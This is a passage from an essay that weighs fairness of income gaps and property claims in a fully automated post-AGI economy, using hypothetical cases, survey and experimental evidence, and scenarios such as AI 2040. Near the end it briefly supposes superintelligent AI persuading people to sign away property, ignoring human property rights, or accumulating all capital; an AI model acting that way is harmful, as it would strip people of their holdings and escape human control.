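Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, had defended a similar view in 1987, arguing that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter morally that some had more. Suppose ten people each need five units of a resource to live and there are only forty. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt also thought that comparing incomes distracts people from working out what they themselves need. In *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, a review of Frankfurt's later book on inequality, Rondel (2016) reads him as concluding that economic equality is not a moral ideal at all.

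Crisp bases his own version on the compassion of an imagined impartial observer, who cares about everyone and feels special concern for the badly off. Non-trivial benefits to people below the point where this special concern ends have absolute priority over any benefit to people above it, and they count for more the worse off the recipient is. Above that point, nobody gets priority. Crisp guesses that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone, which is a much more generous standard than meeting basic needs.

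Paula Casal objected in 2007 to the second half of the sufficiency view. She accepted that it matters whether people have enough, but denied it follows that nothing else matters. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes her complaint that Frankfurt never shows it "does not matter how unequally additional resources are distributed" once everyone has enough. In Case A, if $30,000 is enough, Frankfurt's view gives no reason to spread the other $700 trillion among billions of people rather than leave it with a million people. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007), Casal concluded that a sufficiency principle can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

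The sufficiency view can also demand too much. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that rare diseases and freak accidents will always push some people below the line. If helping them always comes before small pleasures for everyone else, society must spend all its spare money on harder and harder cases, and nobody can have more than enough. Applied strictly, a standard that seems generous to the owners in Case A could take nearly everything they have.

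Some defenders of the sufficiency view have moved to a milder claim, the "shift thesis", that our reasons to help people change, but need not disappear, once they have enough. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, notes that every version of the sufficiency view must still hold that some threshold matters morally. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes people who are indifferent to gaps above the threshold from those who take no position on them. Someone who takes no position could say that Case A provides enough for everyone without saying that it is fair.

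### An upper limit on wealth

Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should be extremely rich. She argues that great fortunes undermine political equality and that the money could meet urgent needs. In her 2024 book on the subject, she suggests a limit of about 10 million dollars, pounds or euros per person in countries with good public services.

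Suppose Case A had a similar limit of $10 million on yearly income. The owners would keep $10 trillion between them, and the remaining $690 trillion would come to $69,000 for every other person. Even if the limit discouraged so much investment that world output fell by two thirds, everyone else would still receive a little over $32,000 each. If output fell further, or if governments had no good use for the money, the limit could amount to levelling down. Robeyns's case for a limit would then depend on the political harm that large fortunes do.

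A standard can include both a floor and a ceiling. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* notes that Casal defined the sufficiency view as rejecting egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the floor, and this definition does not rule out a ceiling.

### How the three cases rank

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Case C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $1,000 trillion | $200 trillion | $1,000 trillion | A and C tie, then B |
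| Income of the worst off | $30,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | A, B, C |
| Equal income with the same average log income | about $30,000 | $20,000 | about $15,400 | A, B, C |
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0 | 0.84 | B, A, C |
| Everyone has at least $15,000 | Yes | Yes | No | A and B pass |
| Everyone has at least $25,000 | Yes | No | No | Only A passes |

The third row uses the logarithm of income because that is roughly how life satisfaction behaves. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, cite evidence that doubling a household's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction, whether the income was $10,000 or $80,000 to start with. To rank the cases, average the logarithms of everyone's income, then find the equal income that would give the same average. In Case C,

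0.95 × ln(12,000) + 0.05 × ln(1,772,000) ≈ 9.64,

and e^9.64 is about $15,400. In Case A the owners' $700 trillion raises the answer from $30,000 to only $30,030. The gap between A and B is also smaller than it looks. By the 0.3-point estimate, a rise from $20,000 to $30,000 is worth less than 0.2 points.

A prioritarian would add extra weight for the worse off on top of this. Economists often use a formula from Anthony Atkinson, in which a dollar counts in proportion to 1/*y*^ε for someone with income *y*. At ε = 0 every dollar counts the same, and ε = 1 gives the logarithm. The equivalent equal incomes, treating all the owners in Case A as equally rich, are:

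| ε | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.25 | $37,800 | $20,000 | $53,500 |
| 0.5 | $30,900 | $20,000 | $29,100 |
| 1 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $15,400 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $12,600 |

Case C ranks first only when the weighting is weak, and it falls below even Case B when ε reaches about 0.7. Most people who care at all about distribution will therefore agree that C is the worst of the three.

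Case A causes more disagreement. Everyone in it is richer than everyone in Case B, so any standard based only on each person's own income must rank A first. People who prefer B must think that comparisons between people matter, or that great wealth harms the relations between them. An assessor may rank A first and still find it unfair, because far more could have been shared in an economy that produces $100,000 per person.

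The other disagreement is about where to draw the line. All three cases pass at any line up to $12,000, and none passes above $30,000. At a line of $35,000, the result depends on how we count failures. If we count the people who have enough, Case C does best, with 5 percent of people above the line, compared with 0.01 percent in A and nobody in B. If we measure the average shortfall, A does best at about $5,000, followed by B at $15,000 and C at about $21,900. Counting people also rewards a government for giving a few dollars to those just under the line and nothing to those far below it.

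### Choosing without knowing one's own place

Rawls argued for his principle by asking what people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. The economist John Harsanyi had asked much the same question, but he expected people to maximise average welfare, while Rawls expected them to maximise the position of the worst off. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer put the question to groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

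The students first read about four rules for distributing income: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximizing the average while limiting the gap between the top and bottom incomes. A sample problem offered four distributions of household income. If the five income classes are equal in size, each rule can select a different distribution.

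| Distribution | Lowest income | Average | Gap between top and bottom | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 | $20,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 | $17,000 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 | $6,000 | Highest lowest income |

In the basic version, each student first passed a test on the rules. In each of four such problems, the student then chose a rule and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student a random income class, which paid $1 for every $10,000 of income, and showed what the other rules would have paid. The group then discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If the members agreed unanimously, their rule determined the final payments. Otherwise, the experimenters picked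 a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 reached agreement. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the organisers ended the session after the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78 percent) chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average alone, seven chose a limit on the gap, and only one chose Rawls's rule. Students said they did not want anyone to starve, but also wanted to keep incentives to work and a chance of earning a lot. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the stakes, presented payments as losses from a $40 credit, and in one version removed every mention of justice. The students' backgrounds and attitudes did not predict which rule their group chose.

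Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who had criticised Rawls on similar grounds. Hare argued that we insure a house against fire to rule out a disaster, not to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Most of the groups chose an income floor as this kind of insurance, but they disagreed about how high it should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the North American sites, close to the poverty level the experimenters had assumed, and about $19,700 in Poland.

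Among the three cases, the popular rule selects Case A if the floor is between $12,000 and $30,000. With a floor of $11,000, A and C tie, even though 95 percent of people in C have less than half of what most people in A have. But the experiments are weak evidence about gaps this wide. The top income in the sample problem was less than three times the bottom one, while an owner in Case A receives about 23,000 times what others do. The stakes were also only a few dollars, while Rawls had in mind a choice about a whole life.

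*Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions* describes a later experiment in which 322 people divided resources among others. They could choose the most equal division, the largest total or the best result for the worst off. Some participants then discussed similar choices in pairs, while others thought about them alone. Discussion moved people away from equality and towards the worst off, and the change lasted at least five months. Thinking alone did not have this effect. In both this experiment and the earlier ones, people who discussed the choices cared more about the worst off than about equality. The results do not conflict, because this experiment did not offer a rule like the one that was popular in the earlier experiments.

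### Mistakes that change the ranking

A fixed line can become outdated as prices rise. Suppose $15,000 a year is enough, of which $5,000 goes on housing, and the owners in Case A then buy so much land that housing costs five times as much. The same life now costs $35,000, so Case A fails even though nobody's income has changed. General inflation has a similar effect. Prices in the United States have more than doubled since the late 1980s, so a floor that a student group set then and never adjusted would now buy less than half as much. An assessor should define the line as a list of things people must be able to afford and price the list again each year.

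An average can hide how poor the worst off are, even if it gives poor people extra weight. If 100 million people in Case A, 1 percent of the population, had their incomes cut to $3,000 each, the equal income with the same average log income would drop only from about $30,000 to $29,300, still far above Case B's. But if the cases were ranked by the incomes of the worst off, Case A would fall from first place to last. Reporting the lowest incomes next to any average would show this.

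Income is also a poor measure of how well people live. For example, Frohlich and Oppenheimer's floors were for households, while the three cases give a figure for each person. A family of four needs more than someone living alone. Even with a Gini of 0, people can differ in illness, disability and how many children they support. For luck egalitarians and prioritarians, these differences can matter as much as the money.

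## Whether plenty for everyone excuses extreme gaps

Case A ranks first on every standard based only on each person's own income, so anyone who calls it unfair has to explain what is wrong with the gap itself. A town of 10,000 people would have one owner on average. That owner would receive $700 million a year, more than twice what all the other residents receive together and about 23,000 times what any one of them receives.

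### Rich by present standards

The defence of Case A starts with how well the other residents live. A family of four on the floor receives $120,000 a year without working, while the median American household had about $84,000 in 2024. The family could also buy things that no amount of money can buy today. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in Europe, died in 1836 of an infection that cheap antibiotics would now cure. If AI laboratories learn to cure cancer and slow ageing, a person on the floor could live longer and in better health than any billionaire now alive.

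Some forecasters imagine a much higher floor. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes its "citizen's dividend" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The payment rises with the production of computing power, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The 2035 payment is about 53 times the floor in Case A.

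A defender of extreme gaps could argue that if everyone had $10 million a year, other people's fortunes would hardly matter. One person might have a nice apartment and a large income while another owns the Andromeda galaxy, but it is hard to see what the second person would do with it. Most people would gladly accept a life without ageing or disease, for themselves and everyone they love, even if strangers owned galaxies. Dwarkesh Patel, however, thinks gaps on that scale would be hard to justify even if everyone had that income.

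The epilogue of *AI 2040* comes closer to the defender's view. In it, people may sell their claims on resources in space, so those who were already rich on Earth can buy up other people's galaxies. Critics read it as presenting a permanent underclass, rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. One critic would still rank that future in the best 5 percent of likely outcomes and objects only to treating the underclass as acceptable. According to Alexander, the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find galaxy auctions too strange.

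The defence depends on the floor being secure and on the owners being unable to turn their wealth into power over everyone else. The second condition is in doubt because the AI Futures Project names irreversible concentration of power, alongside extinction, as a likely result of the present race. The first is doubtful too. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes a calculation of when 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth could give everyone $500,000, but its main concern is that societies will have less reason to care about people once they no longer need their work. In politics, people can also easily drop the two conditions and treat extreme gaps as acceptable even when not everyone is rich and safe.

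Case C does not meet even the basic terms of this defence. A family of four outside the rich nation receives $48,000, so many people in today's wealthy countries would be poorer than they are now.

### What diminishing returns imply

The defender assumes that an extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. Studies of income and happiness support this, though they have not established a point at which money stops helping. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that Americans' daily mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to collect 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans of how they felt at random moments. Mood in his data kept rising with the logarithm of income. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data in 2023 and found that mood levelled off only among roughly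 the unhappiest fifth of people.

Schmidt and Juijn report that each doubling of income adds about 0.3 points of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. If that pattern held at every income, the gap in Case A would still matter, because an owner's income is about 14.5 doublings above the floor, which would add about 4.4 points. But a resident on the floor who rated life at 7 would then have to rate an owner's life at 11.4, so the pattern must break down below an owner's income. Nobody knows where, because the surveys include very few people with incomes in the millions.

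The same assumption also gives a strong reason to share, because if great wealth does little for the owners, they lose little by giving most of it away. If yearly income were capped at $10 million and world output stayed the same, each owner would lose about 2 points by the 0.3-point estimate, and each other person would gain about 0.5. There are 10,000 other people for every owner, so the total gain would be about 2,800 times the total loss.

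A defender can answer that the owners will not spend most of their income. If they invest nine tenths of it, $630 trillion a year goes into building machines, and each owner spends $70 million, about 2,300 times the floor. Taxing the invested money to pay for other people's consumption would slow growth and could leave everyone poorer later. Some economists therefore prefer to tax what the rich spend. But the government could also give people shares in the machines, which would change who owns them without reducing their number.

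### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, or whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have. Examples include a quiet house by the sea and a place at the most admired school. Robots can build any number of houses, but only a limited number will fit on the same beach.

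Suppose people on the floor in Case A spend a fifth of their income on land, a total of $60 trillion a year, and the owners spend a tenth of theirs, or $70 trillion. With a fixed amount of land, the owners, who are one person in ten thousand, would hold 54 percent of it by value, leaving 46 percent for everyone else. In Case B everyone has the same money to bid with, so an ordinary person could afford more than twice as much land as in Case A, despite having $10,000 less to spend.

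Governments can weaken this effect by taxing land, keeping the coast public, or allotting places by lottery, as Yosemite National Park does with permits to climb Half Dome. Builders can also create good new places, perhaps including virtual ones. The objection is strongest where a government leaves scarce places to the highest bidder, so an assessor should ask which goods will remain scarce and how people will get them.

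Status is harder to share out. Only one person can be the richest in a town, and equal incomes would not create more first places. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people who became equal in one respect would start comparing themselves in others. Many people already care more about their standing in a chess club or a church than about the incomes of strangers. But money can buy standing in many of those groups, through donations, sponsorship or coaching.

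Ordinary goods become positional when people use them against each other. A resident who sues the town's owner might have an excellent AI lawyer and still lose because the owner has thousands of times as much computing power. Courts could give both sides the same system, but they would have to prevent the owner from secretly using a better one. Political influence is the most serious case, because people who have enough of it can change the rules for everything else.

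Critics of the epilogue add that poverty still kills people in rich countries. Fewer people die of hunger and plague, but some die because they cannot afford medicine or a home. The critics expect a richer society to reveal new shortages in the same way. A defender can reply that these deaths show the minimum everyone gets is too low, and that raising it would prevent them however much the owners had. This is a good reply when producers can make more of what people lack, but it fails when there is too little for everyone and the owners can outbid the rest.

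### Length of life and computing power

So far, each extra dollar has added much less to life expectancy as people get richer. In a 2016 study, Raj Chetty and colleagues matched 1.4 billion American tax records to death records. Men in the richest 1 percent lived 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1 percent, and the difference for women was 10.1 years. Life expectancy rose with income at every level, but the richest men lived only about a fifth longer than the poorest. Income explains only part of the difference, since poor health can lower earnings.

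Critics of the epilogue think this could change completely. People who stopped ageing or moved their minds onto computers would still need a steady supply of usable energy, and the universe contains a limited amount. Someone with a thousand galaxies could therefore live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. More computing power could also let a digital person think faster and fit more experience into each year. The poorer person would die far sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade AGI arrived, which some critics compare to the rich taking all the firewood in winter.

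One reply is that the difference would not matter for a very long time. A person who will live 100 billion years is no worse off during those years if somebody else will live 10 trillion. Superintelligent AI might find a way around the limits physicists now accept, though nobody should count on it. Another reply is that extra years might lose their value, much as extra rooms in a mansion do. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull. But if the owners still wanted the extra years enough to buy them, other people would probably want them too. The defender's argument about luxury goods does not answer the objection about lifespan, so the force of that objection depends on how much people should care about very distant years.

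In the early decades of Case A, the price of treatment would matter much more than the supply of galaxies. If a treatment that stops ageing cost $50,000 a year, only the owners could afford it, and the other 9.999 billion people would grow old and die.

### A gap that nobody can escape

People accept large fortunes today partly because they think fortunes reward talent and effort, or because they hope to become rich themselves. Both reasons would be much weaker in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe. In Case A, someone could be clever, careful and hard-working all their life without getting noticeably closer to the owners' wealth.

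A defender can point out that permanence also protects people on the floor, provided the floor is permanent, because losing a job can't push them into poverty. If the floor grows with the economy, as the dividend in *AI 2040* does, children will also be richer than their parents, even though their rank never changes. That may satisfy someone who cares mainly about living standards, but it offers less to someone who values being able to change their own position.

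Permanence also removes the chance to correct a mistake. People disagree about whether gaps like Case A's are fair, and a society that is unsure has good reason to keep its options open. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses an idea from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, in which every probe sent to colonise another star would carry a superintelligent AI to stop colonists from seizing others' resources. The essay calls for enforcement with "100% reliability" in every inhabited star system. This could prevent wars, but it could also preserve an unfair division long after almost everyone had come to regret it.

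*On Owning Galaxies* argues that today's property rights may not survive the arrival of superintelligence. The *AI 2040* team has suggested releasing resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent after a century and so on, which would leave some decisions to later generations.

### Waste

Suppose twenty people owned 99 percent of the reachable universe and did nothing useful with it. Civilisation would be about 1 percent as large as it could have been, with far fewer people and far less happiness. If the owners used their share superbly, nothing would be wasted, but the complaint about fairness would remain because nobody else would have owned any of that 99 percent or had a say in how it was used.

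Waste can also occur without a gap. Case B is perfectly equal but produces $800 trillion a year less than Case A. In Case A, the waste depends on what the owners do with their $700 trillion. The whole world would benefit if they paid for medical research and gave away the results, but if they built private monuments, the world would lose more than twice the combined income of everyone on the floor.

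Defenders of concentrated ownership reply that nobody can judge waste neutrally, and that equal shares could be wasted too. Some readers of *AI 2040* worry that dividing the universe equally would give a large part of it to religious fundamentalists, who might use AI to keep their communities from ever changing their beliefs. Others answer that tolerating other beliefs has worked better than fighting wars over them, and that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere. Wide ownership at least spreads the risk of bad judgement, since one foolish owner among ten billion could do very little harm. If twenty people owned nearly everything, one of them could waste a twentieth of it.

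### Does being behind make people unhappy?

A defender of Case A can accept that some goods are positional and still say that the gap itself does no harm. Some evidence suggests, however, that people care about their relative position. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) surveyed 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents could choose to earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same either way. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Respondents cared much less about rank when asked about holiday time. These were hypothetical choices by a small and unusual group, and people may choose differently when they would really lose half their income.

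Erzo Luttmer (2005) used a survey that interviewed about 10,000 Americans twice, several years apart, and compared their answers with average earnings in their local area. People were less happy when their neighbours earned more, and the effect was about as large as that of an equal fall in their own income. It was stronger among those who spent more time with neighbours. Luttmer could not assign people to neighbourhoods at random, so other local differences may explain part of the result.

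David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random group of employees at three University of California campuses about a website that listed everyone's salary, and later surveyed the staff. Among those told about the website, people who earned less than the typical colleague in a similar job became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, roughly 6,400 people, but the random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of neighbourhoods.

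These results apply only partly to Case A. People mostly compared themselves with neighbours and colleagues, and 9,999 of every 10,000 people in Case A have the same income. A resident might rarely think about the one owner in town, just as few people today worry about the richest person in their country. The comparison would hurt more if the owner's life were constantly visible, or if residents had to ask the owner for things they needed.

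Studies suggest that rank can affect health even when nobody is poor. The first Whitehall study followed 17,530 men in the British civil service, all with secure jobs, for seven and a half years. Men in the lowest grade were 3.6 times as likely to die of heart disease as men in the highest grade. Smoking and other known risks accounted for only part of the difference. But lower-grade civil servants also had less control over their work, and people in Case A might have no bosses at all. The study is therefore better evidence that hierarchies can harm health than that income gaps do.

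The largest review, by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues in *Nature*, combined 168 studies with more than 11 million participants and found no general harm from inequality. People in more unequal places did not report lower well-being, and a link with poor mental health disappeared once the researchers corrected for journals' preference for striking results. But inequality was linked to worse mental health in samples of low-income people. The researchers judged 80 percent of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and an average over a whole area can miss losses among the poor if the rich gain.

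The review is better evidence in defense of Case A than the smaller studies are against it, but it covers societies that were less unequal than Case A and in which most adults could still work. Nobody has studied how people feel when they are permanently unnecessary to the economy and live on payments from those who own it.

### Objecting to unfairness

People may object to a gap even if it doesn't make them unhappy. Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011) asked 5,522 Americans how wealth should be divided. On average, respondents wanted the richest fifth to hold about 32 percent of it, while that fifth actually held about 84 percent. They wanted some inequality, but much less than existed. In Case A, the top fifth receives 76 percent of income, not counting wealth, and nearly all of that goes to the owners.

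Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom (2017) argue that such answers are really about unfairness. In many laboratory studies people divide money equally, but the recipients have usually done nothing to deserve different amounts. When one recipient has worked harder, people often prefer to give that person more. Starmans and her colleagues conclude that the public dislikes inequality mainly when it comes from an unfair process.

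Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden ran an experiment with about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each participant decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers, one of whom had received $6 and the other nothing. Participants in both countries accepted much more inequality when the better-paid worker had been more productive than when a lottery had decided the payment. Norwegians split the money equally more often than Americans. How the gap had arisen affected participants' choices much more than whether redistribution wasted some of the money.

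On this evidence, people in Case A would probably judge the owners by how they came to own so much. They might accept the fortune of someone whose company had cured a disease, but resent an heir who received the same $700 million for doing nothing. However, the workers in the experiment were strangers who did not have to live in the same town, and none could lose more than six dollars.

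## Whether existing property and shares should carry over

If people judge a fortune by how its owner got it, their judgment of Case A depends on what the owners did to get theirs. In most accounts of the transition, they only held the right assets when it began. Pre-transition claims are the property, shares and other legal rights that people hold at that point. If Trammell and Patel are right that ownership will determine income once machines do the work, honouring all of these claims would permanently fix most families' economic positions.

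Some writers extend the question to space. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, and the world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion. If buyers valued all those galaxies as highly as everything people own today, the average galaxy would cost $25,000. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people trade claims to galaxies. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill instead expects "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to grab resources in space holds them indefinitely. He thinks this could waste almost all of their potential value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that governments will probably soon decide who may own resources mined from asteroids, and that their decision could set a precedent for everything farther out.

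### Reasons to honour existing claims

Robert Nozick gave the classic defence of private fortunes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a holding is just if the owner acquired it fairly from nature, or received it as a gift or in a voluntary exchange from someone entitled to it, whatever the overall pattern of wealth. In his example, everyone starts with equal shares, and a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks how this result can be unfair when the start was fair and every fan paid willingly. Customers who pay for AI services enrich the owners of those services in the same way.

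Nozick's theory does not protect all existing property. He thought that people may take unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off, so nobody may seize the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Claims made in space under "seizers keepers" would have to pass the same test. He also held that past theft and fraud should be corrected, and conceded that old injustices might be serious enough to require a more active state for a time. Anyone who relies on Nozick to defend Case A therefore has to show how the owners' land, minerals and companies first became private property.

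People also plan around property. A retired teacher may have worked for forty years expecting her pension fund to keep its shares, and if a government cancels them, people will doubt its other promises. But this justifies protecting only what savers could reasonably expect. A 5 percent return on all $500 trillion of the world's assets is $25 trillion a year, or 2.5 percent of income in Case A. Governments could pay present owners that return and still have 97.5 percent of income to divide by some other rule.

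Investors who backed AI companies that might have failed can ask for more. Someone who puts $1 million into a venture with a one in a hundred chance of success needs a payoff of $100 million to break even on average. The average owner in Case A receives seven times that every year, forever. Governments need people to keep investing after the transition, and Trammell and Patel think saving will affect growth more then than it does now. That is a reason to tax new savings lightly. A one-time tax on existing holdings falls on investments people have already made, so it does not discourage new ones as long as people believe the government will not repeat it.

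The last reason is peace. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that stable property makes violent seizure unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next. The biologist John Maynard Smith found a similar logic in animal contests. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 2 points, and the loser of a fight loses 4 points from injury. Animals that always fight lose 1 point on average when they meet each other. In a stable population where half fight and half retreat, each animal gains half a point per contest on average. If every animal instead fights only when it arrived first, and otherwise leaves, nobody gets hurt, the average gain rises to 1, and no single animal can do better by breaking the rule.

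In the model, a clear rule that everyone recognises prevents fights, but the rule need not favour whoever came first. Animals would also avoid fights if they always let the newcomer win. A law that gave each person an equal share could also keep the peace, provided everyone knew about it in advance and nobody had the power to ignore it. Existing ownership has the practical advantage that courts and registries already record it.

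### Whether first owners keep their lead

Early owners might lose their lead even if nobody takes anything from them. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares the worry about "seizers keepers", in which those who seize resources first keep them, with Marx's prediction that early industrialists would end up with everything. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell resources to people who can use them better, and people who invent new uses keep part of the gain. An owner who holds out for a higher price encourages someone to invent a substitute.

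Goldstein and Salib prefer dividing space into clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property, even if these go to whoever arrives first. They argue that under common ownership, nobody has much reason to put a resource to good use. With very small equal shares, a builder has to strike a deal with thousands of owners, any one of whom can block the project.

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse had raised a harder case, in which two parties both want as many resources as possible, value every extra galaxy equally and don't mind waiting. Neither can gain from a trade unless the other loses, so the first division would be final. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade can increase the total. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. More galaxies become unreachable every year, so faster ships would let both sides reach more of them.

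This is a good argument that resources will be put to use, but it gives little reason to expect that wealth will spread. When an owner sells an oil field to someone who can run it better, the owner keeps the proceeds. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, and Rockefeller became richer as shares in the successor companies rose. Innovation spreads wealth when the innovators are newcomers, as Henry Ford was. Trammell and Patel expect few newcomers once AI systems do the inventing, because the systems will belong to people who are already rich.

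Goldstein and Salib do not oppose redistribution. They rely on a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, a society can choose any distribution of wealth and then leave the rest to markets. Their case for markets is therefore as compatible with equal starting shares as with existing ones. Their objection to small shares also weakens if they are right that AI will make bargaining very easy, since a builder's AI could then negotiate with thousands of owners at once.

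### Reasons not to honour them

Just before the transition, a 25-year-old nurse might have no savings but expect to earn $50,000 a year for forty years, while a 65-year-old might have already earned the same amount and saved $500,000. Automation would wipe out the nurse's main asset, $2 million of future pay, and make the older person's savings grow. A rule that preserves shares but not expected wages would protect only the older person. It would also leave existing debts in place. Trammell and Patel note that many Americans with no net wealth have borrowed against their future wages, and they would still owe the money after the wages had gone.

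Any cut-off date also separates people who are otherwise alike. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by giving about 80,000 people 100 shares each in new regional and village corporations. The law covered only people alive on 18 December 1971. Children born after that date got shares only if they inherited them or the corporation later chose to include them. In an economy without wages, a child born after such a cut-off would have no other way to catch up.

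Supporters of existing claims can say that some owners worked hard for what they have, but the income from a founder's shares goes on to heirs who did none of the work. In the automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, income already has almost nothing to do with merit. The machines also rely on knowledge that many generations built up together, which gives people who own no shares a reason to claim part of the proceeds.

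A permanent ranking would also affect how people behave before it takes hold. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want a noticeable share of future wealth to take unusually large investment risks. They write that such a person will probably go bust but has no other hope of catching up. This may be sensible advice for a small investor, but the same incentive could lead the head of an AI company to skip safety tests or fight any law that might delay the payoff. *AI 2040*'s space supplement recognises this danger, and the epilogue sets aside 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. Critics expect people to fake altruism to get a share.

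Secure property can prevent fights over things people already own while encouraging a rush for things nobody owns yet. A government could reduce the rush by honouring only claims from before some past date and taxing later gains heavily. Recent investors would then complain, with some justification, that the government had changed the rules after they had paid.

### How people judge luck and effort

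In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, an experiment in the US and Norway by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, people accepted far more inequality when it came from work than when it came from a lottery. The same researchers and Erik Sørensen then ran a much larger study, *Fairness Across the World* (2026), with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, the researchers worked with the Gallup World Poll, and participants made real decisions about other people's money with nothing to gain themselves.

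Worldwide, the source of a gap mattered much more to people than the cost of reducing it. But people in different countries disagreed about whether gaps from luck are fair. Meritocrats, who accept gaps from effort but reject those from luck, were most common in the West. Many countries also had substantial numbers of libertarians, who accept both kinds, and egalitarians, who accept neither. People around the world believed that luck contributes more to inequality than merit does.

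A meritocrat would let a founder who built a useful company keep their shares, but might take most of an heir's. A libertarian would leave both alone, and an egalitarian would divide both. So people writing an international rule about claims that predate the AI transition cannot rely on a shared sense of fairness, even though most of the disagreement is about luck.

Investors fall somewhere in between, because they chose to gamble and then got lucky. In *Just Luck* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2013), participants took risks and then decided how to divide the winnings. Many thought it enough that everyone had faced the same choices, but most still favoured some redistribution after the results were known. This only partly supports AI investors' claims, since people without savings never had the chance to buy shares. The experiments also involved small sums and strangers, and they measured what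 people find fair, which may differ from what is fair.

### Claims that nobody enforces

The argument may be pointless if property rights do not survive. *On Owning Galaxies* describes them as entries in government databases that matter only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had a stronger military and took their gold. Even a superintelligent AI that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign their property away. An AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

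That leaves out an AI that follows instructions and obeys the law but is neither hostile nor a moral reformer. Companies now train their models to behave this way. If this training still works at much higher levels of ability, the first superintelligent systems may uphold existing property because the law requires it, and few people will have time to change the law during a fast transition.

Assadi proposes letting AIs own property as a further safeguard. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs that depended on the property system would not rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine a system they valued highly. *On Owning Galaxies* answers arguments like this by suggesting that AIs might respect one another's property and ignore ours, much as people ignore the marks dogs leave on trees. In *dos capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if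 AIs can own capital, they will end up controlling all of it, because the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. Human owners might then keep all their shares and still become a tiny part of the economy.

Uncertainty about enforcement gives owners a selfish reason to share. Suppose an owner in Case A thinks there is a 40 percent chance of keeping $700 million a year, which makes the expected income $280 million. If giving up half of the $700 million won enough public support to raise the chance of keeping the rest to 90 percent, the expected income would rise to $315 million.

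### How Russia's equal vouchers became unequal

Issuing equal claims at the start may not keep ownership equal for long. In October 1992 Russia began offering each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for a fee of 25 roubles. People could use the voucher to bid for shares in state companies at auction, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. By mid-1994 the government had transferred about 14,000 medium-sized and large companies to private owners.

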